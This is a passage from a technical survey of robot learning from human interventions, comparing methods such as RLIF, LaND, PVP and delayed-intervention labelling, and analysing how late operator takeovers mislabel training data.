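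The reward is −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step, including those under human control. A reinforcement-learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest total reward, where a discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. High values are now good, the reverse of the cost function above. With the factor of 0.99 that Luo and colleagues used, a penalty $k$ steps ahead counts as $-0.99^k$. In the 60-second recording, the penalty falls on the last frame before the 40-second mark. The first error frame comes 39 steps earlier and gets a return of −0.68. The first frame of the attempt gets −0.02.

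This removes the need to choose a pre-takeover window, but the frame at 30 seconds, where the policy was still working properly, also gets a return of about −0.37. A single recording can't show that this frame didn't contribute to the takeover, so the algorithm needs enough other attempts that pass through similar states and don't end in a takeover. An uncorrected frame receives no penalty at that moment, but it can still get a low value because of what usually follows.

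Luo and colleagues model the operator as having two separate abilities, skill in doing the task ($\pi^{\text{exp}}$) and judgement about how well it is going ($Q^{\text{ref}}$):

$$
P(\text{takeover}\mid s)=
\begin{cases}
\beta & \text{if } Q^{\text{ref}}(s,\pi^{\text{exp}}(s)) > Q^{\text{ref}}(s,\pi(s))+\delta\\
1-\beta & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

In this model, the operator compares what they would do with what the policy is about to do. If their action looks better by more than a tolerance $\delta$, they take over with probability $\beta$, which was about 0.95 in the experiments. The model allows for some missed errors and some unneeded takeovers, provided they occur at random, but it does not account for the operator's reaction time.

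The main theorem bounds how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one. The bound is the shortfall of the operator's own skill or the shortfall of a policy that acts on the operator's judgement, whichever is smaller, plus a term that grows with the tolerance $\delta$. The corresponding bound for DAgger includes only the shortfall of the operator's skill. In theory, an operator who controls the robot poorly but judges its behaviour well can therefore train a good policy, but only if the learner maximises the takeover reward. Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, but the theorem compares only upper bounds, and the method with the smaller bound can still do worse on a given task.

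### Weak operators and random takeovers

The simulated tests paired each method with operators of different skill on three tasks: turning a pen with a robot hand, walking on two legs, and hopping. Operator skill and the scores use the same scale, on which 100 per cent matches a reference expert.

| Task and operator skill | RLIF | RLIF with random takeovers | Human-gated DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
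| Pen, about 90% | 88.5 | 42.9 | 73.5 |
| Pen, about 10% | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| Walker, about 110% | 109.0 | 106.5 | 53.6 |
| Walker, about 20% | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| Hopper, about 110% | 109.2 | 93.8 | 80.3 |
| Hopper, about 15% | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 |

With a weak operator on the walker task, human-gated DAgger scored about as low as the operator, while RLIF still exceeded 100. Behaviour cloning on the starting demonstrations alone scored 44.5, so copying the weak operator's corrections made the policy worse. Part of RLIF's advantage may come from those demonstrations, which Luo and colleagues took from expert datasets for the simulated tasks. Random takeovers carry no information about the policy's behaviour, so the fairly high hopper scores in the random-takeover column must come from something else, probably the demonstrations and the operator's own actions.

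RLIF tolerates bad corrections, but it depends heavily on takeovers happening at the right moments. The weak operators in the table lacked only skill. On the walker, the judgement about when to take over came from data that a 110 per cent expert had generated. When Luo and colleagues replaced it with judgement based on a 60 per cent expert, the score with the 20 per cent operator fell from 102.9 to 66.8. With judgement based on a 10 per cent expert, it fell to 33.6. Even the best operator's score dropped to 78.9 with the poorest judgement, though that figure varied widely between runs.

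With a person supervising a real arm, RLIF learned in six rounds, or about 20 minutes, to insert a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and it succeeded in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding 95 per cent of the time after seven rounds. The arm received 10 commands a second, so each penalty fell a tenth of a second before the operator touched the controller, and the learning algorithm had to trace the mistake back from there. Each attempt lasted at most five seconds, so it never had to trace back further than that.

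For a while, it was unclear whether this approach would work for today's large policies. In 2025, Xia, Yang and colleagues argued in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* that reinforcement learning scales poorly to such policies because value functions are hard to train and make learning unstable. That objection is weaker now that RECAP trains a value function alongside a large policy, although RECAP still assumes good corrections, an assumption RLIF was designed to avoid. A separate problem is that a robot can earn a perfect score by doing nothing if the reward consists only of takeover penalties.

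### Predicting disengagements and planning around them

Three years before RLIF, *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) used the same signal without a reward function. A network was trained to predict disengagements, and a planner chose actions for which the predicted probability of disengagement was low. The robot, a small wheeled vehicle, drove along pavements while a person followed with a remote control. The person took over when the robot hit something or drove into the street or a driveway, or was about to.

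The network takes the current camera image $o_t$ and a sequence of $H$ possible steering commands. For each step of the sequence, it outputs the probability $\hat d$ that the robot will be disengaged at that point:

$$f_\theta(o_t, a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1}) \rightarrow \hat d_t,\dots,\hat d_{t+H-1}$$

At every step the planner searches for the sequence of commands with the lowest sum of these probabilities and carries out the first command. A second term can steer the robot towards a destination, but the test routes had no junctions and Kahn and colleagues switched it off.

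Disengagements are rare compared with normal driving, so Kahn and colleagues made up half of every training batch from sequences that ended in one. These sequences were cut short because the robot's drive ended at the disengagement, so they filled the remaining steps with random steering commands labelled "disengaged". They assumed that nothing the robot did after that point would have got it out of trouble.

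An uncorrected frame is labelled "engaged". This label records what happened, and becomes a judgement only when the planner favours commands with low predicted disengagement. A frame shortly before a takeover is also labelled "engaged", but its prediction targets include the disengagement a few steps later, so the model learns to associate the commands that followed with disengagement. The sequence length, $H$, determines how far before a takeover this effect reaches, as a pre-takeover window does in other methods.

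The data covered six hours and 17.4 kilometres of pavement, with 1,926 disengagements, or one every nine metres. On 2.3 kilometres of new pavement, LaND drove an average of 87.5 metres before a disengagement, compared with 13.4 for behaviour cloning. The cloning baseline left out everything within two metres of a disengagement, much like the zero-weight window in Sirius. But the recordings came from earlier versions of the competing policies, so even after this filtering the baseline was imitating mediocre driving. A reinforcement-learning baseline with a reward of −1 per disengagement, the same idea as RLIF, averaged 2.0 metres. Kahn and colleagues assembled this baseline from existing code because the original was not public. Its poor result may be due more to the algorithm than to the reward, since RLIF later did well with a similar reward.

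Training on another 1.3 kilometres of driving raised the average distance on the same stretch from 101.2 to 218.3 metres. Some of that gain may come from familiarity with the route. The test, like the training labels, relies on a human's decision to disengage, so it measures how well the robot avoids disengagements and would not reveal a fault that the supervisor tends to overlook.

### Desirable and undesirable actions

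Large language models also learn from human preferences, and Xia and colleagues adapted one of the training methods to robots. Their policies are vision-language-action models, which take images and an instruction and produce robot actions. Preference training usually has people compare two answers to the same prompt. A robot can't easily supply such pairs, because after knocking over a cup, it can't return to exactly the same state to try a better action. Xia and colleagues therefore started from KTO, which needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each example.

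Each step gets a code as its label. The 10 steps before a takeover get a 0, which means undesirable. Expert demonstrations and the policy's uncorrected frames get a 1, human corrections get a 2, and both codes count as desirable. Of these methods, this one treats uninterrupted actions most favorably, because it gives them the same code as expert demonstrations.

Training compares the new policy $\pi_\theta$ with a frozen copy from the start of the round, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

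$$r_\theta(o,a)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid o)}$$

A positive $r_\theta$ means that the action has become more likely. The objective to maximise is

$$
v=
\begin{cases}
\lambda_D\,\sigma(r_\theta - z_0) & \text{for desirable actions}\\
\lambda_U\,\sigma(z_0 - r_\theta) & \text{for undesirable actions}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that flattens out at 0 and 1, and $z_0$ measures how far the policy as a whole has moved from the frozen copy. Training makes desirable actions more likely and undesirable ones less likely. Because $\sigma$ flattens out, pushing a bad action's probability closer to zero eventually does little to improve the training objective.

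The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ deal with a quirk of these models. Many of them express a movement as a series of tokens, each standing for a small range of values. The model's probability for the correct token can be low whether its preferred movement is off by a millimetre or by ten centimetres. Xia and colleagues therefore convert the prediction back into a movement, measure its distance from the recorded one, and divide by the total distance in the batch to get $w$. They then set

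$$\lambda_D = 1-e^{-\beta_D w}, \qquad \lambda_U = e^{-\beta_U w}$$

where $\beta_D$ and $\beta_U$ are constants. A desirable action gets more weight if the policy is still far from it, and an undesirable one gets more weight if the policy is still close to it.

The comparison covered four simulated tasks, with 50 attempts per task in which a person could take over. The starting policy succeeded in 40.5 per cent of trials on average. Imitation learning on the new data did not help. A DAgger-style mixture reached 39.0 per cent and a version of Sirius 39.5, although Sirius had improved the smaller policies that Liu and colleagues trained. KTO reached 44.5 per cent, averaged over its four task scores (the paper prints 43.5), and the new method reached 48.0. All of KTO's deficit came from two tasks, mostly from the coffee machine task. The task scores are multiples of 2 per cent, which fits 50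 trials per task, and with so few trials the gap between KTO and the new method could easily be chance.

The difference was clearer when Xia and colleagues trained on altered scenes and then tested the original tasks. The mean success rate fell from 39.3 to 30.7 per cent with the DAgger-style mixture and to 28.0 with Sirius, but rose to 45.3 with the new method. They attribute this result to the comparison with the frozen copy, which discourages the policy from losing existing skills. Plain KTO uses the same comparison, and its success rate stayed at 39.3 per cent. So this part of the benefit seems to come from staying close to the old policy and would not depend on whether the undesirable labels are accurate.

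On a real arm that had to fit a square block onto a peg, the method succeeded in 85 per cent of 20 trials, while the starting policy and DAgger each succeeded in 65 per cent. With the peg in new positions, the method succeeded 55 per cent of the time, the starting policy 25 per cent and DAgger 10 per cent. The demonstrations for this task ran at 20 actions a second. If the policy ran at the same rate, the undesirable window covered half a second, a quarter as long as the window in Sirius, and anything that went wrong earlier would have counted as desirable.

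### Scoring the action that the human overrode

The methods so far penalise what the policy did before the takeover. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, penalise what it would have done afterwards. While the human drives, the policy keeps proposing actions that never reach the controls, and the log stores each proposal $a_n$ beside the human's action $a_h$. Their method, PVP, which they first presented in 2023, trains a value function to give the human's action +1 and the proposal −1:

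$$J^{\text{PV}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\,|Q_\theta(s,a_h)-1|^2+|Q_\theta(s,a_n)+1|^2\,\big]$$

This produces two actions for the same state, the kind of paired comparison that Xia and colleagues considered hard to obtain. Only one of the actions was carried out, but the policy can compute an action for any state without executing it.

An uncorrected frame has no label. Its value comes from temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the value of each step to agree with the value of the next state. Without rewards, the target is

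$$Q_\theta(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;\gamma\,\max_{a'}Q_\theta(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Peng and colleagues describe the uncorrected steps as aligned with human preferences, but the formula uses them only to pass values from one state to another.

As a result, PVP oddly gives a high value to the step that caused the takeover. The human acts in the next state, and the human's action is worth +1, so the target for the policy's last step is about $+\gamma$. Expert Intervention Learning and RLIF would mark that step as bad. PVP can teach the policy what to do once it is in trouble, but its labels don't directly penalize getting into trouble.

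Peng and colleagues explain why it doesn't work to use a simpler scheme that rewards human actions with +1 and overridden ones with −1. The algorithm needs the state that followed each rewarded action, but overridden actions were never carried out, so only the +1 for human steps remains. In a preliminary experiment, the policy learned nothing useful, however much the human helped. Behaving badly earned the most reward because it kept the human in control. RLIF avoids this problem by penalising the start of a takeover and giving no reward for the human's steps.

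Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, applied the method to real robots. Their version, PVP4Real, keeps the value function and adds ordinary behaviour cloning on the human's actions, which holds the policy close to what the human did. They object that Expert Intervention Learning needs a carefully tuned setting to decide which of the policy's actions led to a takeover, and that it then imitates the policy's other actions, which are unreliable. The first objection is fair, but the second is overstated, because the constraint only sets an upper limit on the cost of those other actions.

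They trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot from scratch in under 15 minutes each, with about seven minutes of human supervision. In a corridor with obstacles and people, the trained policy passed 85 per cent of static obstacles and 90 per cent of moving people, compared with 50 and 45 per cent for behaviour cloning on a similar amount of human data. It also made every emergency stop correctly, compared with 60 per cent for cloning. When the four-legged robot had to follow a person who turned sharply, a movement absent from training, the policy succeeded in all 20 trials and cloning succeeded in none.

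These tests show that learning from takeovers works on real robots with little data. They can't show whether the negative labels helped, because the only competing method learned without any takeovers. The relevant comparison was in a driving simulator, where Peng and colleagues report that PVP4Real completed more drives, with less help, than Expert Intervention Learning. The operator there was a trained program that took over whenever it gave the policy's action a low enough probability. As in the simulations by Spencer and colleagues, hesitation never delayed a takeover.

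### The 60-second recording under each method

The methods disagree most about the error itself, which runs from 36 to 40 seconds. They would assign these labels:

| Method | Where the negative signal falls | What the frame at 36 seconds counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Expert Intervention Learning, two-second window | 20 policy frames, from 38 to 40 seconds | Good enough |
| RLIF | The last policy frame before 40 seconds | Unpenalised, but with a return of −0.68 |
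| LaND | Predictions for 40 seconds onwards | Engaged, with a warning if the planned sequence reaches 40 seconds |
| Action preference optimisation | 10 policy frames, from 39 to 40 seconds | Desirable |
| PVP and PVP4Real | The policy's 80 overridden proposals, from 40 to 48 seconds | Unlabelled, with a value passed back from later states |

Action preference optimisation would make 30 of the 40 error frames more likely, and Expert Intervention Learning would treat 20 of them as acceptable. Setting the window wrongly has a larger effect here than in Sirius, because the window determines both which actions training suppresses and which it treats as good. If the operator had reacted within half a second, both windows would have started before the error and marked sound behaviour as bad.

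## Late takeovers and the mislabeling of the seconds before them

Every method that marks the seconds before a takeover as bad has to guess when the robot's error began, because the log records only the later moment when the operator took control. The time between the two, called the takeover delay, $D$, varies between takeovers, even for the same operator on the same robot.

### What happens during the delay

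The delay has four parts:

$$D = D_{\text{visible}} + D_{\text{notice}} + D_{\text{wait}} + D_{\text{act}}$$

An error first has to have a visible effect. The operator then has to notice it, may wait to see whether the robot recovers, and has to take the controls.

How soon an error becomes visible depends partly on the camera. *ValueFormer* (Sa, Stulov and Bhageria, 2026) describes a Chef Robotics station where two robot arms assemble sandwiches. The wrist camera there shows a missed grasp several seconds before its consequences appear in the overhead view. An operator who watches only the overhead view will take over late, however closely they pay attention. Other errors have no clear start. A car that drifts slowly towards the edge of its lane makes a small error at every step, and no single step looks alarming.

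In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) had people supervise simulated cars and saw several kinds of late takeover that they had not tried to induce. On multiple occasions the operator failed to react in time. At other times the operator watched a mistake develop and seemed to be giving the car a chance to correct itself. Some takeovers came too late to prevent the crash.

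Deliberate waiting can delay a takeover far more than reaction time does. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), one participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when a robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. Experienced participants tended to leave the robot alone for longer than novices did.

The two-second window in Sirius is based on the operator's average reaction time, which covers noticing an error and acting on it. It leaves out the time before the error became visible and any time the operator spent waiting before taking over. Operators may also wait longer as training goes on. Zhu and colleagues expect them to trust an improving policy to recover from minor mistakes. If they do, a window tuned in the first round will be too short in later rounds.

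There is some direct evidence that people step in after things have already gone wrong. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with teleoperation supervised a simulated robot on three tasks while it was learning. The robot made less progress just before takeovers than at other times, which suggests that the participants acted once it had stalled. The action that caused a stall may have come some time before it. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) reports that many corrections came very late in the task and that these were less informative, but a correction late in the task isn't necessarily long after an error.

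### The cost of a fixed window

Suppose a method marks the last $W$ seconds before every takeover as bad and everything earlier as good. Suppose also that the robot behaved badly from the start of the error until the takeover. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{error labelled good} &= \max(0,\; D-W)\\
\text{sound behaviour labelled bad} &= \max(0,\; W-D)
\end{aligned}
$$

With a two-second window, a takeover that comes four seconds after an error begins leaves the first two seconds of the error labelled as good. If the takeover comes after one second, the window also covers one second of good behaviour, which is then labelled as failure. A log with one takeover of each kind has three mislabelled seconds.

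No choice of window brings the total mislabeled time below three seconds in this example. Between one and four seconds, each half second added to the window removes half a second of error from the good set in the late case but adds half a second of sound behaviour to the bad set in the prompt case, so the total stays at three seconds. Outside that range, the total is larger. Reducing it below three seconds requires some information about the delay of each takeover.

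The best fixed window depends on which mistake does more harm. Let a second of error labelled good cost $a$ and a second of sound behaviour labelled bad cost $b$. Lengthening the window slightly saves $a$ for every takeover with $D>W$ and costs $b$ for every takeover with $D<W$. The two balance when

$$P(D \le W) = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If labelling an error as good does as much harm as labelling good behaviour as bad, the best window length $W$ is the median delay. If it does three times as much harm, the window should cover three quarters of all delays. A long window does little harm in Sirius, which only drops the frames inside it, but more in action preference optimisation, which trains against them.

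The actions between the start of the error and the takeover may not all be bad, either. A policy may make one wrong turn and then steer sensibly from a bad position. When Zhu and colleagues applied Expert Intervention Learning to their simulated cars, they tried windows of 5 and 30 steps before a takeover. Marking all 30 steps as bad worked poorly, and so did marking every frame outside the window as good. They concluded that the 30 steps contained both good and bad actions, and eventually counted only frames more than 30 steps before a takeover as good.

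### What a late correction can teach

Delay also matters for methods that never label the seconds before a takeover, because a late correction shows only how to escape a bad situation. For example, a safety driver who brakes just before a collision demonstrates only emergency braking.

Zhu and colleagues measured this effect with human-gated DAgger on Humanoid, a standard simulated body with many joints. They trained on three sets of expert data that had the same size but different average delays:

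| Delay in the expert data | Reward | Termination figure |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,165 | 2.14 |
| Average | 3,714 | 4.33 |
| High | 3,343 | 6.69 |

The high-delay policy lost about a fifth of the reward and had three times the termination figure. A trained expert program, rather than a person, made the takeovers because the body is too hard for people to control. The program took over when the accumulated difference between its actions and the policy's grew large enough. This let Zhu and colleagues set the delay precisely, but the program was never distracted or startled, so the test measures only the effect of starting a competent correction late.

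A takeover can also come too early. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies takeovers that the robot requests, after which the expert finishes the attempt. In one simulated test, the arm had to open a drawer and then grasp an object in an unfamiliar pose. The expert took over at one of six fixed steps, and every dataset contained the same number of expert actions. Policies trained on takeovers at the very start succeeded in 42 per cent of trials, compared with 78 per cent for takeovers at step 80. When the expert takes over at the start, much of the data covers behaviour that the policy has already mastered. This fits the Humanoid result, because the immediate takeovers came before any error. The most useful corrections seem to begin close to the point where the policy can no longer continue on its own.

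Zhao and colleagues also included a simulated supervisor who took over only after a failure. With the same number of expert actions, training on its corrections produced a worse policy than training on full demonstrations in 12 of 15 combinations of task and model. People often take over sooner, so the comparison probably overstates the problem for a careful operator. But it shows that a correction can be less useful than a full demonstration if most of it consists of undoing damage.

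Methods that turn the takeover into a penalty must instead work out which earlier action led to it. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, tested this with a simulated expert that stopped the robot a fixed number of steps after the policy first did something unacceptable. Their version of RLIF succeeded in 62 per cent of trials with no delay and 1 per cent with a delay of 32 steps. At intermediate delays, success ranged from 27 to 46 per cent with no steady trend and wide margins of error, so the results support a collapse at long delays but not a smooth decline. Pronovost and colleagues attribute the collapse to the difficulty of assigning credit. Discounting is unlikely to explain it, because with a factor of 0.99 a penalty 32 steps ahead still keeps 72 per cent of its size.

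Their own method, RIFT, adds a second penalty for departing from the policy $\pi_0$ that the robot started with. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(-\phi(s_t,a_t)-\omega\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)]\big)\Big]$$

where $\phi$ is the probability of a takeover, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\omega$ sets the strength of the second penalty. RIFT succeeded in at least 99 per cent of trials at every delay up to 64 steps. A misplaced penalty does less damage when the starting policy already knows most of the task, because the policy has to stay close to it. The protection is only as good as that starting policy. When Pronovost and colleagues started from a policy that had learned only to avoid takeovers and succeeded about half the time, RIFT barely changed its success rate.

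### Asking operators how late they were

An operator can rarely say that an error began 3.4 seconds ago, but may well know that they waited until the last moment to take over. Zhu and colleagues developed a method, Learning from Delayed Interventions, that uses rough judgements of this kind.

The method assumes that the operator has an internal cost $c^*(s,a)$ for every action and adds these costs up over the last $w$ steps. A takeover happens when the total exceeds a tolerance $\alpha$:

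$$C_t=\sum_{i=t-w}^{t}c^*(s_i,a_i) > \alpha$$

This accumulated-error model implies that milder errors produce longer delays. With a tolerance of 3 and $w=30$, an error that adds 1 per step leads to a takeover at the fourth step, and one that adds 0.1 leads to a takeover at the thirty-first. An error that adds 0.09 per step never leads to a takeover, because the sum covers 31 steps and reaches only 2.79. So a fixed window will tend to be too long for sudden mistakes and too short for gradual ones. Because the model also represents distraction as a high tolerance, it can't distinguish an operator who didn't see the error from one who saw it and didn't mind.

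After a takeover, the operator gives it one of four grades, which serves as the value of $\alpha$:

1. The car made a minor mistake, such as a small deviation or slight slowdown.
2. It made a significant mistake. Without a takeover it would have crashed within 10 steps, or it slowed down a lot or missed a clear opportunity to complete the task.
3. It was in a critical state and needed an immediate takeover.
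4. It had already crashed, or the operator took over but could not prevent the run from ending.

These grades measure danger and not time, so nobody has to estimate seconds. Operators can also assign them after all the driving is over.

The grades make it possible to compare stretches of recording. Suppose segment $i$ ended in a takeover and segment $j$ did not. If the tolerance in segment $i$ was at least as high as in segment $j$, then

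$$C_i > \alpha_i \ge \alpha_j \ge C_j$$

and segment $i$ must contain more error. A grade-3 takeover therefore ranks as worse than an uncorrected stretch with a tolerance of 2. A grade-1 takeover and an uncorrected stretch with a tolerance of 3 allow no comparison, since the operator may have let larger errors pass in the second.

A network $c(s,a)$ learns to reproduce these rankings. It turns the summed costs of two segments into a probability and pays a loss when that probability is low:

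$$P(i \text{ worse than } j)=\frac{e^{\sum_t c(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})}}{e^{\sum_t c(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})}+e^{\sum_t c(s_{j,t},a_{j,t})}},\qquad \ell_{\text{pref}}=-\ln P$$

If the totals are 2 and 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Only the totals matter, so the labels don't mark any particular frame as bad. Training pushes actions that also occur in uncorrected segments towards a low cost, and with enough recordings the high costs should end up on the actions that distinguish the segments with takeovers. That could separate good frames from bad ones within the same few seconds, which a window can't do.

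A second loss fixes the scale. Zhu and colleagues add random noise $\epsilon$ to a human action $a^*$ and train the network to predict a cost equal to the size of the noise:

$$\ell_{\text{expert}}=\big(c(s,a^*+\epsilon)-\|\epsilon\|\big)^2$$

The policy then imitates the human wherever there are human actions and chooses low-cost actions in all recorded states.

People supervised the cars in the driving tests. Zhu and colleagues raised the target tolerance over time to imitate operators who come to trust the policy. A run terminated when the car left the road, drove on the wrong side or hit another vehicle. The share of runs that ended this way was:

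| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Intervention Learning | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Human-gated DAgger | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Learning from Delayed Interventions | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

On Highway, Expert Intervention Learning drove the fastest of these three and terminated every time. Zhu and colleagues explain that it rewards states without a takeover, which makes its cost function too optimistic when operators act late. But on the other two roads it terminated slightly less often than human-gated DAgger, so late takeovers don't make it fail everywhere. Highway also had the most takeovers, over 2,200, which favours a method that learns from their timing.

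Part of the Highway result comes from extra data, because the new method also used unsupervised drives in which every termination automatically received grade 4. Without those drives its termination rate was 0.50, still well below the 0.85 of human-gated DAgger. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the operators' grades with the target tolerance for each drive, the rate was 0.58. The grades therefore contain useful information, but even the cruder labels beat the other methods on this road. The comparisons don't work alone. The rate was 0.99 without the second loss, and 0.84 with the second loss but no comparisons.

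On the high-delay Humanoid data, the new method reached a reward of 3,863, compared with 3,344 for human-gated DAgger. If these are the same data as in the delay test, the new method recovered roughly 60 per cent of the reward lost to the delay. The size of the recovery is uncertain, because the spread of each score is around 300 and a baseline that used direct comparisons between pairs of recordings reached 3,739.

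Operators give grades only after takeovers, so the method has to assume the tolerance during an uncorrected stretch. It also treats every human action as free of error, but in *Q-OIL*'s human data, a reference value function scored the person's action higher than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections.

The recorded motion may give some information about lateness without asking anyone. Zhao and colleagues compare the robot's motion just before a takeover with the expert's first motion afterwards. If the expert moves the arm back the way it came, the takeover was probably late. If there is no reversal and the policy would have chosen nearly the same actions as the expert, it was probably early. They use this comparison to adjust when the robot next asks for help, and success rose on both tasks where they tested the adjustment. The same comparison could sort old takeovers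 by lateness where the log stores enough to recompute the policy's choices. It would miss errors that need no reversal, such as when the robot has stopped.

### Leaving the doubtful seconds unlabelled

Researchers can also leave frames unlabeled when the right label is uncertain. Sa and colleagues call the control-source flag a "lagging" indicator and correct for the lag. Their network for monitoring the sandwich station, ValueFormer, estimates both task progress and whether something is going wrong. To train the second estimate, they label frames as bad from 1.5 seconds before a takeover until 3 seconds after it. They exclude frames between 5 and 1.5 seconds before the takeover from this part of the training, and label earlier frames as good unless they fall within either window of another takeover.

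Under the earlier assumption that the robot behaves badly throughout the delay, the gap removes much of the mislabelling:

| Rule | Delay of 1 s | Delay of 4 s | Delay of 6 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-second window | 1 s of sound behaviour marked bad | 2 s of error marked good | 4 s of error marked good |
| Six-second window | 5 s of sound behaviour marked bad | 2 s of sound behaviour marked bad | No mislabelling |
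| 1.5-second window, gap back to 5 s | 0.5 s of sound behaviour marked bad | No mislabelling | 1 s of error marked good |

This leaves 3.5 seconds of recording unused per takeover, or at most 19 minutes over the 333 takeovers in Sa and colleagues' data. The loss is small for a detector but may matter more for a policy that needs examples of how to avoid trouble.

Sa and colleagues trained one version of the detector on hand-labelled mistakes and another on the same labels plus those from takeovers, then tested both on 24 held-out recordings. Adding the takeover labels raised average precision from 0.38 to 0.82. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the detector finds more of the bad frames with fewer false alarms. With the threshold set so that 5 per cent of good frames triggered a false alarm, the detector trained with takeover labels flagged 95 per cent of mistakes before the operator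 reacted, up from 35 per cent without them.

This comparison shows the value of adding takeover labels but not of shifting them, because Sa and colleagues report no version with unshifted labels. They also tried a longer shift of 2 seconds with a gap that reached further back, and all 48 versions with takeover labels beat all 6 without them. The exact shift therefore seems to matter little within that range.

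The test labels also come from takeovers, as Sa and colleagues point out, so the precision score measures agreement with where the operator intervened. A detector that learned the operator's habits, including which failures they tend to miss, would score well. The test recordings come from the same collection as the takeover labels used for training, while the hand labels come from other recordings, so some of the gain may come from familiar conditions.

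The warning time is more independent, because Sa and colleagues measured it from the unshifted flag. The median warning came 2.4 seconds before the takeover, earlier than any frame the rule marks bad for that takeover. Signs of trouble were evidently often visible before the 1.5-second mark. Sa and colleagues also say the network's predictions lag the true failure by several seconds. If this applies to the same recordings, some errors probably began more than 5 seconds before the takeover, where the rule labels them good.

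They then used the detector in place of a fixed window. Starting from intervention weighted regression, they gave zero weight to autonomous frames in the takeover recordings that the network classified as failing. Completed sandwiches rose from 14 out of 20 (70 per cent) to 17 out of 20 (85 per cent). Two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about 45 per cent of the time ($p=0.45$), so the difference could easily be chance. The comparison policy also picked an ingredient that it had already placed on four occasions. The new policy never did this, and neither did the original policy, before any training on takeovers. The unfiltered takeover data may have introduced the error, but the tests took place in separate sessions and the counts are small.

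### Moving the correction back in time

Removing bad labels still leaves the policy without an example of what it should have done when the error began. The operator's correction could have supplied one if it had started sooner.

*Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning* (Bi, Dhiman and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to account for late takeovers. In a series of images used to illustrate the problem, a simulated car is already out of its lane three images before the expert acts. The paper's model assumes that the expert takes over at time $t$ because of the danger at time $t-k^*$, where $k^*$ is an unknown reaction delay.

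Their remedy, Backtracking, keeps the last $M$ steps in memory. When the expert takes over, it replaces the recorded actions in those steps with values between the action $M$ steps earlier and the expert's first action. Suppose $M$ is 4, the car was steering straight four steps ago, and the expert now turns the wheel to 0.8 on a scale where 1 is full lock. With even spacing, the three steps in between become 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Backtracking thus turns frames that Sirius would drop, and that Expert Intervention Learning would mark as bad, into examples to imitate. The method assumes that the action $M$ steps earlier was still good. If the delay was longer than $M$ steps, the new values start from a bad action.

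Bi and colleagues combined this with a policy that first predicts where the car should be a short time ahead and then chooses actions to get there. A late correction spoils the path around the takeover, but the car has often returned to the intended path a little later, so the predicted destination is less sensitive to the delay. Predicting 1.25 seconds ahead worked best of five values between 0.25 and 3.75 seconds. In simulation, the combination drove further and longer without a takeover than versions that lacked either part. They also ran Backtracking on a small remote-controlled truck, which needed less takeover data as training went on, but did not compare it with another method there.

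Ren and colleagues shift whole paths instead of single actions, using their 11,162 takeovers from production cars. Let $\mathbf{p}_t(s)$ be the car's recorded position $s$ seconds after time $t$. A path with the correction moved $\Delta$ seconds earlier is

$$\tau_{t,\Delta}=\{\mathbf{p}_t(0.1k+\Delta)-\mathbf{p}_t(\Delta)\}_{k=1}^{60}$$

This takes the six seconds of driving that begin $\Delta$ seconds from now and slides them back to the car's current position. If the driver swerves three seconds from now, a two-second shift makes the swerve begin one second from now. Ren and colleagues create five such paths for each moment, with shifts from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. They discard a shifted path if its initial speed differs from the car's by more than 5 metres per second or its initial heading by more than 30 degrees.

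Any of these shifts may be wrong, so a separate network scores the shifted paths alongside the recorded path, the driving model's own 32 plans and random variations of those plans. It is trained to give higher scores to paths close to the recorded one, but in the six seconds before a takeover it mostly learns to score the recorded path below the alternatives. The highest-scoring path replaces the training target only within those six seconds, and only if it outscores the recorded path by a set margin. This changed about 34 per cent of the targets in that window. The driving model then trains on the revised targets.

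The scoring network chooses a correction for each scene instead of applying one delay to all scenes. But its own training still uses a fixed window. When the driver reacted within one second, five seconds of good driving still count against the recorded path. The margin and the competing candidates limit the effect of this mistake but do not eliminate it.

The full method succeeded in 81.60 per cent of 587 reconstructed scenes, compared with 75.30 per cent for direct imitation and 70.87 per cent for the deployed model. When another car cut in, direct imitation slightly lowered the success rate, from 86.94 to 84.90 per cent, while the full method raised it to 92.65 per cent. Late responses are a plausible cause of the drop, since a cut-in leaves little time to react, but the test doesn't separate late corrections from unneeded ones.

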